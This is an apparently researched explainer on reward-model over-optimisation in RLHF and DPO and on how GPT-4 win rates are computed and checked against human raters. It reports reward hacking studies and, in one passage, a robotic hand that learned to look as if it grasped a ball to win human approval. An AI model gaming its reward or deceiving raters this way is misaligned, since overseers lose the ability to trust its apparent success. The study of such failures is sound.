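Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This β is unrelated to the β that weights KL divergence in the training objective.

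For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero. Its height there is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, and the whole gain is gone at 25 nats. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more gently. Its slope is infinite at the starting policy, so it can't be right very close to that point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

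Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. For best-of-N, doubling N from 128 to 256 raises the divergence only from 3.86 to 4.55 nats. Under PPO without a penalty, the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps meant about four times the divergence.

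When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Divergence can come from changes that don't affect the reward, and a small, targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour.

This objection does not overturn the sentiment result, because DPO and PPO share an objective that includes KL divergence. If 5 nats of PPO's KL divergence come from changes that bring no reward, the frontier should show that. Gao and colleagues were instead asking how hard each method had optimized against an imperfect proxy.

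Under this defence, though, the frontier measures only how well a method optimises the stated objective. Readers don't see KL divergence. They may prefer a policy that writes reviews in a slightly different format to one that repeats the same three compliments, even if the first has the larger divergence.

Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty to PPO improved the frontier for the proxy reward, giving more reward at the same divergence, but brought no measurable gain in gold reward at that divergence. The penalty worked much like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Still, a frontier drawn with a learned reward model is less trustworthy than one drawn with the reward that produced the labels.

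### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO's results deteriorate with over-optimisation even though it trains no separate reward model. They tuned models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β.

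All three methods compare the implied rewards of the two answers in a pair, but their loss functions differ. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows. SLiC's loss stops falling once the gap reaches a fixed margin, and IPO's loss rises again if the gap grows beyond the margin.

Under all three methods, quality improved and then declined as KL divergence increased. With a weak constraint on divergence, many runs performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse from then on. The smallest model reached high divergence and deteriorated almost immediately. Quality declined least under IPO, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation.

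Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than a gold reward model to judge quality, measuring the win rate against the dataset's human-written summaries, so the decline is a decline in GPT-4's verdicts. Gao and colleagues' PPO curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-N curve, did about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and a fall but don't favour the PPO formula over the best-of-N one.

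Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implied reward's accuracy in ordering pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate, so they were little help in predicting the decline. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline, so growing length can't be the whole explanation.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) takes these findings to suggest that over-optimisation is intrinsic to preference-based training. That is a strong conclusion given how well the largest IPO model held up. A more modest conclusion is that leaving out the reward model does not remove over-optimisation.

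In the sentiment test, over-optimisation would lower the classifier's score at high KL divergence. But this is unlikely to happen because the labels contain no noise, the training texts come from the reference policy, and tone is probably much easier to learn than the quality of a summary. A method whose score does not fall in this test may still deteriorate on harder tasks.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues used the gold-reward design again with newer models, including proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt from a fixed reference policy.

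The square-root-logarithmic law fitted the peak gold reward closely for every proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost exactly as well for the smallest proxy, and there were statistical grounds for preferring the square root only for the two larger ones. A KL budget smaller than the law suggests leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues either picked the answer with the highest proxy reward or reweighted the existing answers with the formula for the optimal policy, without training any policies. Both procedures avoid the wasteful drift that Gao and colleagues saw under PPO. The law therefore describes what a given amount of preference data can support, and a real training run may fall short of it. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

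### From synthetic rewards to people

A synthetic reward lets an experimenter label as many pairs as needed and change one condition at a time. This let Gao and colleagues separate the effect of a proxy reward model's size from the effect of its training data, and it let the sentiment test show that PPO fell short even with the true reward. Disagreement among human raters would make both results less clear.

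But a synthetic experiment measures only how the proxy differs from the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels can also differ from what people want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people who judged it rewarded the appearance, and a gold reward model trained on their judgments would do the same. Gao and colleagues also caution that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, in which case a proxy would match a gold model better than it matches human raters.

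The second gap can be large. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary 97% of the time. A gold reward model that had learned this preference would reward copied openings highly, so copying would count as success in any experiment that treated its scores as the truth.

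## How is a GPT-4 win rate computed?

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues computed GPT-4 win rates for two tasks, summarising forum posts and answering chatbot users' queries.

### From test prompts to verdicts

The summarisation test used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which pairs each post with a human-written summary. DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Each policy summarised posts from the test set, and the human-written summaries were the baseline.

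For dialogue, the prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Each conversation ends with two alternative responses from a language model, one of which a human rater marked as better. Rafailov and colleagues took test conversations with a single exchange and used the preferred response as the baseline. A 50% win rate therefore means matching the better of two responses, which is harder than matching the average one.

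Rafailov and colleagues sampled the policies' answers at several temperatures from 0 to 1 and computed a win rate for each temperature. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a program picks one using the temperature T. It first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first token's probability rises to 0.84 at T = 0.25. At T = 0, the program always picks the most probable token.

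The judge was gpt-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 from March 2023. For each post, it received the text, two summaries labelled A and B in random order, and a question. Rafailov and colleagues wrote a simple and a concise version of the question. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 had to choose the summary that "does a better job of summarizing the most important points". The concise prompt added that the summary should leave out unimportant or irrelevant details, and that "A good summary is both precise and concise." They wrote the concise version because, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did. Their main results use the concise prompt.

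The dialogue prompt gave GPT-4 the user's query and two responses and asked which was more helpful, leaving GPT-4 to decide what counted as helpful. In one example, a user asked for the home address of a wealthy businessman. The DPO model refused, while the baseline response gave some background on his family but no address. GPT-4 chose the refusal for stressing privacy and the law, although the prompt mentioned only helpfulness.

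Under all three prompts, GPT-4 had to write one sentence comparing the two answers and explaining its choice, then only the letter A or B on a new line. Only the letter counts towards the win rate, but the sentence can influence the letter that follows because GPT-4 writes one token at a time.

### The results

On TL;DR at a temperature of 0, DPO's summaries won about 61% of comparisons and PPO's won 57%, which was PPO's best result. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's was much less sensitive to temperature. Preferred-FT did little better than the model it started from, and best-of-N sampling also had a lower peak win rate than DPO.

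These figures don't mean that DPO beat PPO 61% of the time, since both played against the human-written summaries. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of a direct comparison. A win rate of 61% corresponds to odds of 1.56 and one of 57% to odds of 1.33. Dividing one by the other gives odds of 1.18 for DPO against PPO, or a win rate of 54%. (This is only an approximation, because the formula applies to single pairs of answers and not to averages over many posts.)

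Rafailov and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare DPO and PPO directly, on summaries they had sampled for a check against human raters. With the concise prompt, DPO at a temperature of 0.25 won 54% of the time against PPO at 0, as the formula predicts. With the simple prompt it won only 47%, so changing the wording of the question changed which method came out ahead. However, the sample had about 150 pairs, so the gap between the prompts comes from a net change of roughly ten verdicts, and neither figure is clearly different from 50%.

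To see how the policies coped with unfamiliar text, Rafailov and colleagues had them summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, without further training. They replaced "forum post" with "news article" in the concise prompt and kept everything else. The win rates against the datasets' own summaries were:

| Test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, temperature 0 | about 61% | 57% |
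| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

Both policies lost to the human-written summaries of news articles most of the time. But the drop in DPO's win rate from 61% to 36% doesn't measure how much worse its summaries became, because the baseline changed too. The Reddit baseline is a line the poster added to a post, while the news baseline is the outlet's own summary points, which are probably harder to beat. The comparison between DPO and PPO is more informative, since both were compared with the same baseline. The same rough calculation as before, applied to the results at a temperature of 0, gives DPO a predicted win rate of about 62% in direct comparisons with PPO on news articles.

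In the dialogue test, DPO was the only method with low enough computing demands for everyday use that improved on the baseline responses. Best-of-128 sampling did about as well but takes too much computation for everyday use. Rafailov and colleagues did not properly compare DPO with PPO. They tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the untuned Pythia-2.8B, the model they had used for DPO, so they treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

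### The win rate as an expectation

The count of A's and B's is an estimate of the following quantity:

W(π, b) = E[ P(y preferred to y₀ | x) ]

Here x is a prompt from the test set, y is an answer from the policy π, and y₀ is an answer from the baseline b. P is the probability that the judge prefers y to y₀. The expectation averages over prompts, the policy's answers and, if the baseline is a model, the baseline's answers. With one answer per prompt and one verdict per pair, each verdict adds 0 or 1 to the sum.

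Some evaluations use P more directly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities the judge gave the two possible verdicts. If the judge puts 80% on the policy's answer, the comparison counts as 0.8 of a win instead of 1. The score then reflects how strongly the judge favored an answer, which a single-letter verdict doesn't show.

If the judge may declare a tie, the experimenter needs a rule for counting it. Suppose a policy wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30. Its win rate is 55% if a tie counts as half a win, 57% if ties are dropped, and 40% if only outright wins count. Counting ties as half is common, and it makes the win rates of the two sides add up to 100%. In the DPO experiments, GPT-4 could not declare a tie, so it had to choose even between nearly identical summaries. If it picks the first one in such cases,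 each side wins half of them on average because the order is random. The average effect is the same as counting half a win, but with added noise.

### Why the win rate?

Zhang and Ranganath argue for the win rate with a proof that starts from the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and the baseline each have only one possible answer. The score should then depend only on the probability P that a rater prefers the model's answer, and should rise with P. It is therefore h(P) for some increasing function h.

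They then require scores to average in the obvious way. If a model behaves like model 1 on 70% of occasions and like model 2 on the other 30%, its score must be 0.7 times the first model's score plus 0.3 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baselines. Any model is a mixture of fixed answers, so these requirements determine its score completely:

score = E[ h(P(y preferred to y₀ | x)) ]

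If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If h takes the log odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, it is the policy's average reward minus the baseline's. The reward that RLHF maximises is then also a kind of win rate.

The averaging requirement limits what a score can measure. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten poems wants them to differ, but an average over single answers doesn't measure variety. It also can't weight a model's worst answers more heavily than h allows, though for medical advice those answers may matter more than the average. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem assumes that an evaluation should be an average of this kind, which seems reasonable for comparing summarisers.

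Even then, the theorem does not specify h, the prompts, the baseline or the rater, and the choice of h can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while another has a 95% chance on half of the prompts and a 20% chance on the rest. The first has the higher ordinary win rate (60% against 57.5%), but the second has the higher average log odds (0.78 against 0.41).

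Zhang and Ranganath also prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the same policy is best against every baseline and for every h. The choice of baseline would then not matter for an ideal training method. But experiments compare imperfect policies, and the guarantee doesn't extend to their ranking.

### When the baseline decides the ranking

Take three chatbots, A, B and C, and a test set with equal numbers of coding questions, requests for advice and requests for poems. The judge is perfectly consistent and ranks the answers as follows:

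- Coding: A is best, then B, then C.
- Advice: B is best, then C, then A.
- Poems: C is best, then A, then B.

A beats B on coding and poems, so it wins two thirds of their comparisons. B beats C on coding and advice, and C beats A on advice and poems, again two thirds of the time. The overall preferences go round in a circle. An experimenter who uses one of the chatbots as the baseline gets these win rates:

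| Baseline | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 67% | C, A, B |
| B | 67% | 50% | 33% | A, B, C |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each chatbot comes first under one baseline and last under another. This happens because the win rate averages over prompts on which the chatbots have different strengths. The verdicts contain no mistakes, so a better judge would not prevent it.

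A judge can also prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A on the same prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They ran every comparison twice in each order and averaged the results. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models were compared. The highest rate came from three models of similar quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23% for every set of models.

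The order of the answers was part of the cause, but GPT-4 Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the order didn't affect any of its preferences. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt slightly reduced the number of cycles, while asking for step-by-step reasoning and allowing ties each increased it. *ELSPR* (2025) tries to remove contradictory preferences from the data used to train judges.

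These contradictions mostly disappeared in the averages. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no case among 20 models where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A over the whole benchmark, though a few appeared when they ran each comparison only once in a random order. They did find smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

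Even so, the ranking depended on the baseline. When each of the 20 models was used as the baseline in turn, only four kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of models had the same rank under any two baselines. These figures probably overstate the effect of inconsistent preferences, because even a one-place move counts as a change, and two models of nearly equal quality can easily swap places by chance. But a reader can't tell from one leaderboard which ranks would change with a different baseline.

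The alternative is a round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every other and the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into one score per model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. With a correction for answer length, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.82 for the fixed baseline and 0.86 for the tournament. Ranking 20 models takes 190 pairings in a tournament, compared with 19 against a fixed baseline. They therefore also proposed a version that needs fewer comparisons because it matches a new model mainly with opponents of similar strength, and it did almost as well as the full tournament.

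### How strong should the baseline be?

A baseline can also be uninformative even when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and one policy's reward is 0.5 higher than another's. Against a baseline that equals the weaker policy, the stronger policy wins 62% of comparisons and the weaker wins 50%, a difference of 12 points. Against a baseline whose reward is 3 higher than the weaker policy's, they win 7.6% and 4.7%, a difference of about 3 points. Detecting the same reward gap then takes many more prompts.

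Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters with recent models. They used Arena-Hard-v2.0, another benchmark with a fixed baseline, which has 500 difficult questions, mainly on software, mathematics and logic, and 250 creative writing tasks. Five judges compared the answers of 22 models in every possible pairing, making about 866,000 comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could then compare the ranking from each possible baseline with the ranking from all the pairings.

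Models from the middle of the field made the best baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, 5 of the 231 pairs of models were ranked in a different order than in the tournament. With OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, as the baseline, 21 pairs were. This is because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every model loses doesn't help rank them. For two models picked at random, the verdicts against o3 differed on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the most informative baseline.

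At these rates, 750 prompts are too few to distinguish closely matched models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% win rate on the informative prompts would take about 1,000 prompts with o3-mini as the baseline and almost 1,400 with o3.

They also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised the rank correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18 when each judged a full tournament. Researchers usually think much harder about the choice of judge than the choice of baseline, and these results suggest they should give the baseline more thought. But no baseline brought the rankings close to the human one. Even the full tournaments correlated with it at only 0.33 to 0.51, so a good baseline mainly recovers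 the judge's own ranking with fewer comparisons.

Whether a baseline is mid-strength depends on the models being compared, so a benchmark that keeps the same baseline for years becomes less informative as models improve. For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair directly. Testing whether DPO beats PPO requires no separate baseline, because one method's answers can serve as the baseline for the other's. Comparing either method with the human-written summaries in the DPO paper instead measures how good it is relative to a person.

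### The judges of 2026

The DPO paper used one judge and one set of answers for each task. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard used the same procedure to build leaderboards for general chatbots, with a model's stored answers as the baseline. The judges have changed more than the procedure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two of Alibaba's Qwen3, all with freely downloadable weights. These judges grade each comparison on a five-point scale from a clear loss to a clear win, with a tie in the middle, but the win rate counts every win as 1, every tie as 0.5 and every loss as 0.

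Nobody can now repeat the DPO evaluation with its original judge through OpenAI's standard service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026, along with gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval. It set 23 October 2026 as the date for gpt-4-0613 and the last version of GPT-4 Turbo. (Its April notice also listed gpt-4-1106-preview for October, although, as a user pointed out in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, the model was already gone.)

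OpenAI is retiring newer judges sooner. The GPT-4 version used in the DPO paper was available for three years, but OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A researcher who uses a commercial judge may therefore have to switch to another during a long project.

It is worse if the judge changes without the researcher noticing. Microsoft's *model retirements*, a page for customers of its Azure cloud service, said in 2025 that Azure would upgrade gpt-4-1106-preview to a version of GPT-4o. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a help page for an automation service, said that GPT-4.1 would process requests to gpt-4-0314 without interruption, but that the menu might still show the old model's name. A researcher who trusted that name would attribute GPT-4.1's verdicts to GPT-4.

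After a judge is retired, its stored verdicts can still be recounted, but nobody can get its verdict on a new method. If the new method's win rate comes from a newer judge, it doesn't belong in the same table as the old figures. For a fair comparison, the new judge must compare all the answers again, including those from the older methods. This is possible only if those answers were published, not just the percentages. Judges with open weights avoid the problem because anyone can keep a copy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also published about 900,000 verdicts, so others can check their results without running a judge.

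## Did GPT-4's verdicts match those of human raters?

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on only one task, summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. But it gave every system a lower win rate than people did, and whether DPO beat PPO depended on how GPT-4's prompt was worded.

### The human study in the DPO paper

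The raters were 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects. Each received an online form with 25 pairs of summaries. One finished too late for the analysis, which left 24 raters and 600 judgments.

In every pair, one summary came from PPO at a temperature of 0, its best setting. The other came from one of three systems of differing quality: DPO at 0.25, the supervised model at 0.25, or PPO at 1. Two people judged each pair that included DPO or PPO at 1, but only one judged each pair with the supervised model, because there weren't enough volunteers. Raters chose "I can't tell", an option for nearly identical summaries, about 1% of the time, and Rafailov and colleagues dropped those judgments.

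| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | Supervised model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, human raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement, human and GPT-4 (simple) | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, human and GPT-4 (concise) | 67% | 79% | 85% |
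| Agreement, two humans | 65% | not measured | 87% |

People and GPT-4 put the three systems in the same order, whichever prompt GPT-4 had. From this and the agreement rates, Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy for human evaluation. (The agreement of 85% to 86% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always chose the summary written at temperature 0 would have reached 83%.)

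In all six cases, GPT-4 gave lower win rates against PPO's temperature-0 summaries than people did. With the concise prompt, the largest gap was for the supervised model, whose win rate was 11 points lower under GPT-4. This gap is unlikely to be chance, because the figures imply that GPT-4 and the human rater disagreed on about 26 of the 122 pairs, and that GPT-4 chose PPO's summary in about 20 of those.

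The error was smaller for DPO, at 4 points, so GPT-4 exaggerated DPO's advantage over the supervised model. Their win rates differed by 22 points according to GPT-4 and by 15 according to human raters. The differences between win rates in the DPO paper's main results may therefore be inaccurate, even where the models are in the right order.

The study also covered only Reddit summaries. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge dialogue and news summaries too, but collected no human judgments for either. For dialogue, they asked GPT-4 a different question about a different kind of text, and the accuracy of its verdicts there is unknown.

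### How the prompt reversed the result

GPT-4 favoured PPO with the simple prompt and DPO with the concise one, while people preferred DPO 58% of the time. Two people usually judged the same pair, so the 272 human judgments contain less information than judgments of 272 different pairs would, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is roughly 51% to 65%. People probably did prefer DPO's summaries, but it is unclear by how much.

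Two reasonable GPT-4 prompts gave opposite answers about whether DPO beats PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to those from human raters. This was a sensible use of the human data, but it means that GPT-4 did not independently confirm that DPO beats PPO.

Choosing a prompt this way also makes it look more accurate than it is, because the researcher selects and tests it on the same comparisons. The effect is probably small with two candidates. But a researcher who tried 20 prompts and kept the one closest to the human win rates would need new human judgments to measure its accuracy.

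The human raters answered the same question as in the simple prompt, choosing which summary better summarised the most important points, with no mention of conciseness. GPT-4 therefore came closer to people's answers when it received a different question from theirs. This is probably because people expect a good summary to leave out unimportant details, whereas GPT-4 gave this less weight unless the prompt specified it.

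People's preferences also depend on the question they are asked. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) asked paid annotators to rank news summaries written by three language models. On one set of articles, annotators chose StableLM's summary over GPT-4's in only 21% of comparisons when asked which they preferred. They chose StableLM's in most comparisons when asked which best captured the main details, but in only 5% when asked which had the fewest unnecessary details.

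The last two questions differ in much the same way as the two prompts in the DPO paper. The better summary for one purpose can be the worse one for another, so a reversal between prompts doesn't prove that the judge is faulty. The problem in the DPO study was that GPT-4 and people answered the same question differently.

### How a judge can agree more often and still get the win rate wrong

In the comparison of DPO with PPO, the simple prompt agreed with people more often than the concise one did (70% against 67%). Yet its win rate was 11 points off, compared with 4 for the concise prompt. The win rates and agreement rates together determine how often each kind of disagreement occurred. Per 100 judgments, the figures are approximately:

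| | Simple prompt | Concise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose DPO | 37.5 | 39.5 |
| Both choose PPO | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Human chooses DPO, GPT-4 chooses PPO | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Human chooses PPO, GPT-4 chooses DPO | 9.5 | 14.5 |

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed 30 times with the simple prompt, and in about two thirds of those cases the humans gave DPO a win and GPT-4 did not. With the concise prompt they disagreed 33 times, but the disagreements were split almost evenly for and against DPO, so most of them cancelled out in the total. The agreement rate depends on the number of disagreements, while the error in the win rate depends only on the difference between the number that favored DPO and the number that went against it.

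A judge that is wrong on 10 pairs out of 100 can therefore be worse for this purpose than one that is wrong on 30. If all 10 errors favour the same side, the win rate is off by 10 points, and if the 30 errors are split evenly, it is exactly right. Someone who wants GPT-4 to label individual pairs for training should care more about the agreement rate. (The 3-point difference in agreement comes from about 8 of the 272 judgments, so it doesn't show that the simple prompt would agree with people more often on new pairs.)

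### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported much higher agreement in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the study that did most to establish the use of LLMs as judges. They tested GPT-4 on general chatbot answers in two settings.

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six chatbots answered them, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4 itself. The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, who were paid about $35 an hour. Each judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast around 3,000 votes. For Chatbot Arena, Zheng and colleagues took a random sample of 3,000 votes by visitors to the site, who were unpaid and asked whatever they liked.

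GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and could declare a tie. If its two verdicts conflicted, Zheng and colleagues counted the result as a tie. They calculated how often GPT-4 gave the same verdict as a randomly chosen person, and how often two randomly chosen people gave the same verdict.

| | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first question, with ties | 66% | 63% |
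| MT-Bench, first question, without ties | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up, with ties | 66% | 67% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up, without ties | 85% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena, with ties | 64% | not measured |
| Chatbot Arena, without ties | 87% | not measured |

The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from the rows without ties. On the first MT-Bench questions, those rows include only 859 of 1,343 votes, because they leave out every comparison in which the person or GPT-4 picked no clear winner, or GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent. These comparisons are presumably harder, but an evaluation still has to count them somehow, and in the DPO experiments GPT-4 had to choose a winner every time.

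Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look strong. Without ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 83% of the Chatbot Arena votes and an early version of Claude on 84%, only slightly below GPT-4's 87%. But both models gave far fewer clear verdicts. With ties included, their agreement fell to 54% and 53%, about 10 points below GPT-4's.

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other in three of the four MT-Bench rows. Zheng and colleagues explain why this comparison favours GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is one third. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sides with the majority will have a higher agreement rate than people do whenever people disagree.

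A more demanding standard is how often a single person agrees with the majority, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the upper limit for GPT-4. On the first questions, this rate was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 came fairly close to the limit without ties, at 85%, but fell well below it with ties, at 66%. It was therefore good at picking the answer most people preferred when there was one, but much worse at recognising when people would call a comparison a tie.

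When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the rater saw GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included things the raters had missed, or their fluency may have swayed raters who had no strong opinion.

### AlpacaFarm

The other large validation of 2023, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), tested whether simulated raters lead researchers to the same conclusions about training methods as human raters do. In its simulator of preference tuning, language models replace humans both in labeling the training pairs and in judging the finished models.

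The simulator uses 13 "annotators", each of which combines an OpenAI model with a prompt. The prompts differ in their format, their examples and the number of pairs the model judges at once. Dubois and colleagues recruited human raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, so these raters were probably more alike than a random group would be.

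The simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, and another person matched it 66% of the time. The best single GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time, but Dubois and colleagues decided against using a single prompt because it led to wrong conclusions about training.

When Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated models with human preferences, the win rate rose with more optimisation and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. When they used a single GPT-4 prompt for both training and evaluation, the win rate did not fall. Best-of-1024 sampling also appeared much better than PPO, whereas people preferred the PPO model. This was probably because GPT-4's labels were too consistent. When they compared further verdicts with the majority of three, human verdicts differed from it 35% of the time and the GPT-4 prompt's only 10%. Once they mixed 13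 annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, the win rate again rose and then fell. As with the two prompts in the DPO study, the judge with the higher agreement rate was less useful.

In their main test, Dubois and colleagues ran the whole process twice, once with simulated annotators labelling the training data and judging the resulting models, and once with people doing both. They scored each model by its win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. This is the strongest early evidence that LLM judges can rank training methods correctly.

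The correlation includes four models that Dubois and colleagues had not trained. Two of them, GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, are easy to place at the top and near the bottom of the ranking. Without those four models, the correlation was 0.94. That is still high, but it is based on only six models, and swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94.

The two adjacent models that swapped places in the ranking were both supervised, one fine-tuned on 10,000 examples and the other on 52,000. People gave the model trained on fewer examples the higher win rate (44.3% against 40.7%), while the simulator favoured the one trained on more (39.2% against 36.7%). Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so neither difference is clearly more than chance, and either ranking could be right. The other mismatch was between ChatGPT and PPO, which people also rated close together,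 within about two points.

The simulator was less accurate about the size of the win rates. It overestimated those of GPT-4 (79% versus 70% from human raters) and ChatGPT (61% versus 53%), and underestimated that of text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model (24% versus 33%). Both kinds of rater evaluated the same models, so these differences come entirely from the judging. The human tests did not include DPO, so AlpacaFarm can't show whether people would have ranked it above PPO.

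### When the systems are close in quality

GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time on MT-Bench and 67% of the time in the DPO study, and much of the difference comes from how unequal the compared outputs were. When Zheng and colleagues separated their results by pair of chatbots, agreement excluding ties was nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs and about 70% for the closest ones, which is near the 67% for DPO against PPO. Agreement in the DPO study also rose to 85% for PPO at temperature 1, which was much worse than its opponent.

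An error of a given size in a win rate is also more likely to change which system wins when the two are close. An 11-point error turned DPO's 58% into 47% and reversed the result, whereas PPO at temperature 1 would have needed a 33-point error to change places with its opponent. Using more prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the judge's bias towards one side. Close comparisons tend to matter most, since researchers usually want to compare a new method with the best existing one.

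In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models to summarise news articles nearly as well as GPT-3.5. They themselves then judged pairs of summaries of 50 articles, and they also collected judgments from crowdworkers and several kinds of LLM judge.

In two comparisons with GPT-3.5, the best GPT-4 method scored 0.11 for agreement with the majority of the experts on overall preference, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A single crowdworker scored 0.06, the majority of three crowdworkers 0.17, and another GPT-4 method −0.02. The best GPT-4 method was thus at least as good as a single crowdworker, but none of these raters predicted the experts' preferences well.

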